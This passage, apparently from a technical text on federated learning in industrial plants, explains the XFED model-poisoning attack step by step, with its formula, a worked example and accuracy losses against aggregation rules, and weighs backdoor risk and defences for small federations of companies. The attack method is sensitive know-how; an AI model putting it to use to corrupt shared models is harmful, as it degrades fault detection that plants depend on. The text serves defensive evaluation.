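Many model-poisoning attacks require information that a real attacker would struggle to get, such as the honest updates or the aggregation rule. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) designed an attack that needs neither. Each malicious member knows only its own data and the shared models it has received, and doesn't communicate with accomplices.

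1. The member trains honestly and obtains a result $\phi^b$.
2. It looks at how the shared model has changed from round to round. For each parameter, it calculates the median change and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of the changes from that median.
3. It combines these values into a distance $\mu$ and shifts its honest result by that distance in the opposite direction:

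$$\phi^m = \phi^b - \mu\,\frac{\phi^b}{\lVert \phi^b \rVert}, \qquad \mu = \lVert \text{med} + \lambda \,\text{mad} \rVert .$$

Suppose the shared model has one parameter, which has moved by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 in the last five rounds. The median is 1.0. The distances from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and their median is 0.1. The tests use $\lambda = 4$, which gives $\mu = 1.4$.

The attacker assumes that honest members' results differ from one another about as much as successive versions of the shared model do. It can therefore estimate how far its own results can differ without standing out. Using the median keeps a few erratic early rounds from distorting the estimate.

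The next table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 20% of members were malicious and the data was evenly distributed. Without an attack, accuracy was 93% to 96% on the digits and 80% to 87% on the photographs.

| Rule | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 80.1 | 63.2 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 53.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 |
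| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 |

FLAME, which did well against backdoors, failed badly here. Mouri and colleagues report that on digits, making 5% of members malicious was enough to break FLAME, FoolsGold and ClippedClustering. Drawing members at random each round did not prevent the attack either. In a simulation with 50,000 members, 20% of them malicious and 500 drawn per round, FLAME lost 68 points on handwritten characters.

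They say they disagree with the 2021 conclusion that plain averaging is enough. But their main tests assume at least 200 times as many malicious members as Shejwalkar and colleagues think possible, so both sets of results could be right. The dispute is about how many members an attacker can take over. Mouri and colleagues point out that malware can spread through infected apps or software updates and then act on each device without further instructions, which avoids the cost and risk of coordinating a network of hijacked devices.

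A loss of 60 or 80 percentage points in accuracy would be obvious in a factory, but smaller losses are harder to detect. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it could have reached 85%.

If the coordinator can collect a small trusted dataset, Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust. The dataset has to be representative. In a test on shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when they skewed the dataset's mix of classes. A coordinator with hundreds of pictures of scratches and three of a rare crack would have the same problem. If no trusted data is available, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum, provided that fewer than 20% of members are malicious.

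### Ten plants that take part in every round

The reassuring results from 2021 and 2026 depend partly on drawing members at random each round, which a federation of ten companies doesn't do. The table compares such a federation with one that draws ten of 100 members per round.

| Federation | Rounds with a malicious member | Average malicious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members, 1 malicious | 10% | 1% |
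| 100 members, 5 malicious | 42% | 5% |
| 100 members, 10 malicious | 67% | 10% |
| 10 companies, 1 malicious | 100% | 10% |

One compromised plant among ten has the same average weight as the largest group of attackers that Chen and colleagues tested, and it can take part in every round. Choosing participants at random only makes the attackers' influence irregular, without reducing their average weight. This irregularity helps if rounds without attackers repair the damage in between.

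In the chalk example, drawing members at random does not by itself slow the backdoor. If five of 100 members had the poisoned pictures, the model's reaction to chalk would grow by 0.025 per round on average and take about 40 rounds to reach 1. When one of ten plants has them, it takes 20 rounds, because the attacker has twice the weight. If ten of the 100 members had the pictures, it would also take about 20 rounds on average.

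Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning in a simulated federation of 50 organisations, where a small share of the organisations' users, such as bank customers, supplied bad data. They found no harm to the shared model under plain averaging, whether the bad data were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few. But one organisation among 50 has 2% of the weight if all count equally, compared with 10% for one plant among ten. The test also measured only overall accuracy. In the water-plant experiments, false data lowered targeted recall without changing the overall score, so this kind of test would have missed the harm.

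They did not test model poisoning in such a federation, because they consider it impractical. An attacker would have to break into a large organisation with professionally maintained software and stay there for many training rounds, or a member would have to break its contract and risk prosecution. They contrast this with ordinary data breaches, in which attackers usually get in briefly and steal information without changing how anything works.

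These are good reasons to expect fewer attacks on a federation of companies than on one of anonymous phones. They are less persuasive for factories than for banks and hospitals, because a plant's cameras and controllers may be old and hard to update. Intruders in industry also sometimes do more than steal information. Mouri and colleagues mention Stuxnet, malware that targeted particular industrial control systems and interfered with the machines they controlled. Stuxnet did not involve machine learning, but it shows that a determined attacker can get inside a well-guarded plant and stay there.

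Mouri and colleagues call coordinated attacks on a federation of companies unrealistic because breaching several secure networks is so difficult. Yet their main tests simulate such federations with a fifth of the members compromised. XFED removes the need for compromised members to communicate, but this doesn't make the break-ins any easier. In a federation of ten, however, one break-in gives the attacker control of 10% of the members, and XFED requires no accomplices.

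The limit of 0.01% for model poisoning assumes that an attacker has to break into phones at considerable cost, which may not hold for device federations in industry. A manufacturer's hundred thousand pumps may all run the same firmware, so a single flaw or corrupted update could expose a large part of the fleet at once. Shejwalkar and colleagues concede that an insider at the company that makes an app could plausibly reach a share above 10%, but add that such a person could probably take over the coordinator as well.

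Attacks on a federation of companies are easier to detect because the members' identities are known. An attacker can't invent members, and unless secure aggregation hides individual updates, the coordinator can compare each company's update with its earlier ones.

With only ten members, the coordinator could retrain the model ten times, leaving out a different company each time. Leaving out an honest plant with an unusual steel grade should make the model worse at that grade, while leaving out an attacker should make it better at detecting the fault the attacker wanted to hide. This would help the coordinator tell unusual but honest plants from attackers, which most aggregation rules can't do, but the coordinator would still need trustworthy pictures of the fault to see the difference.
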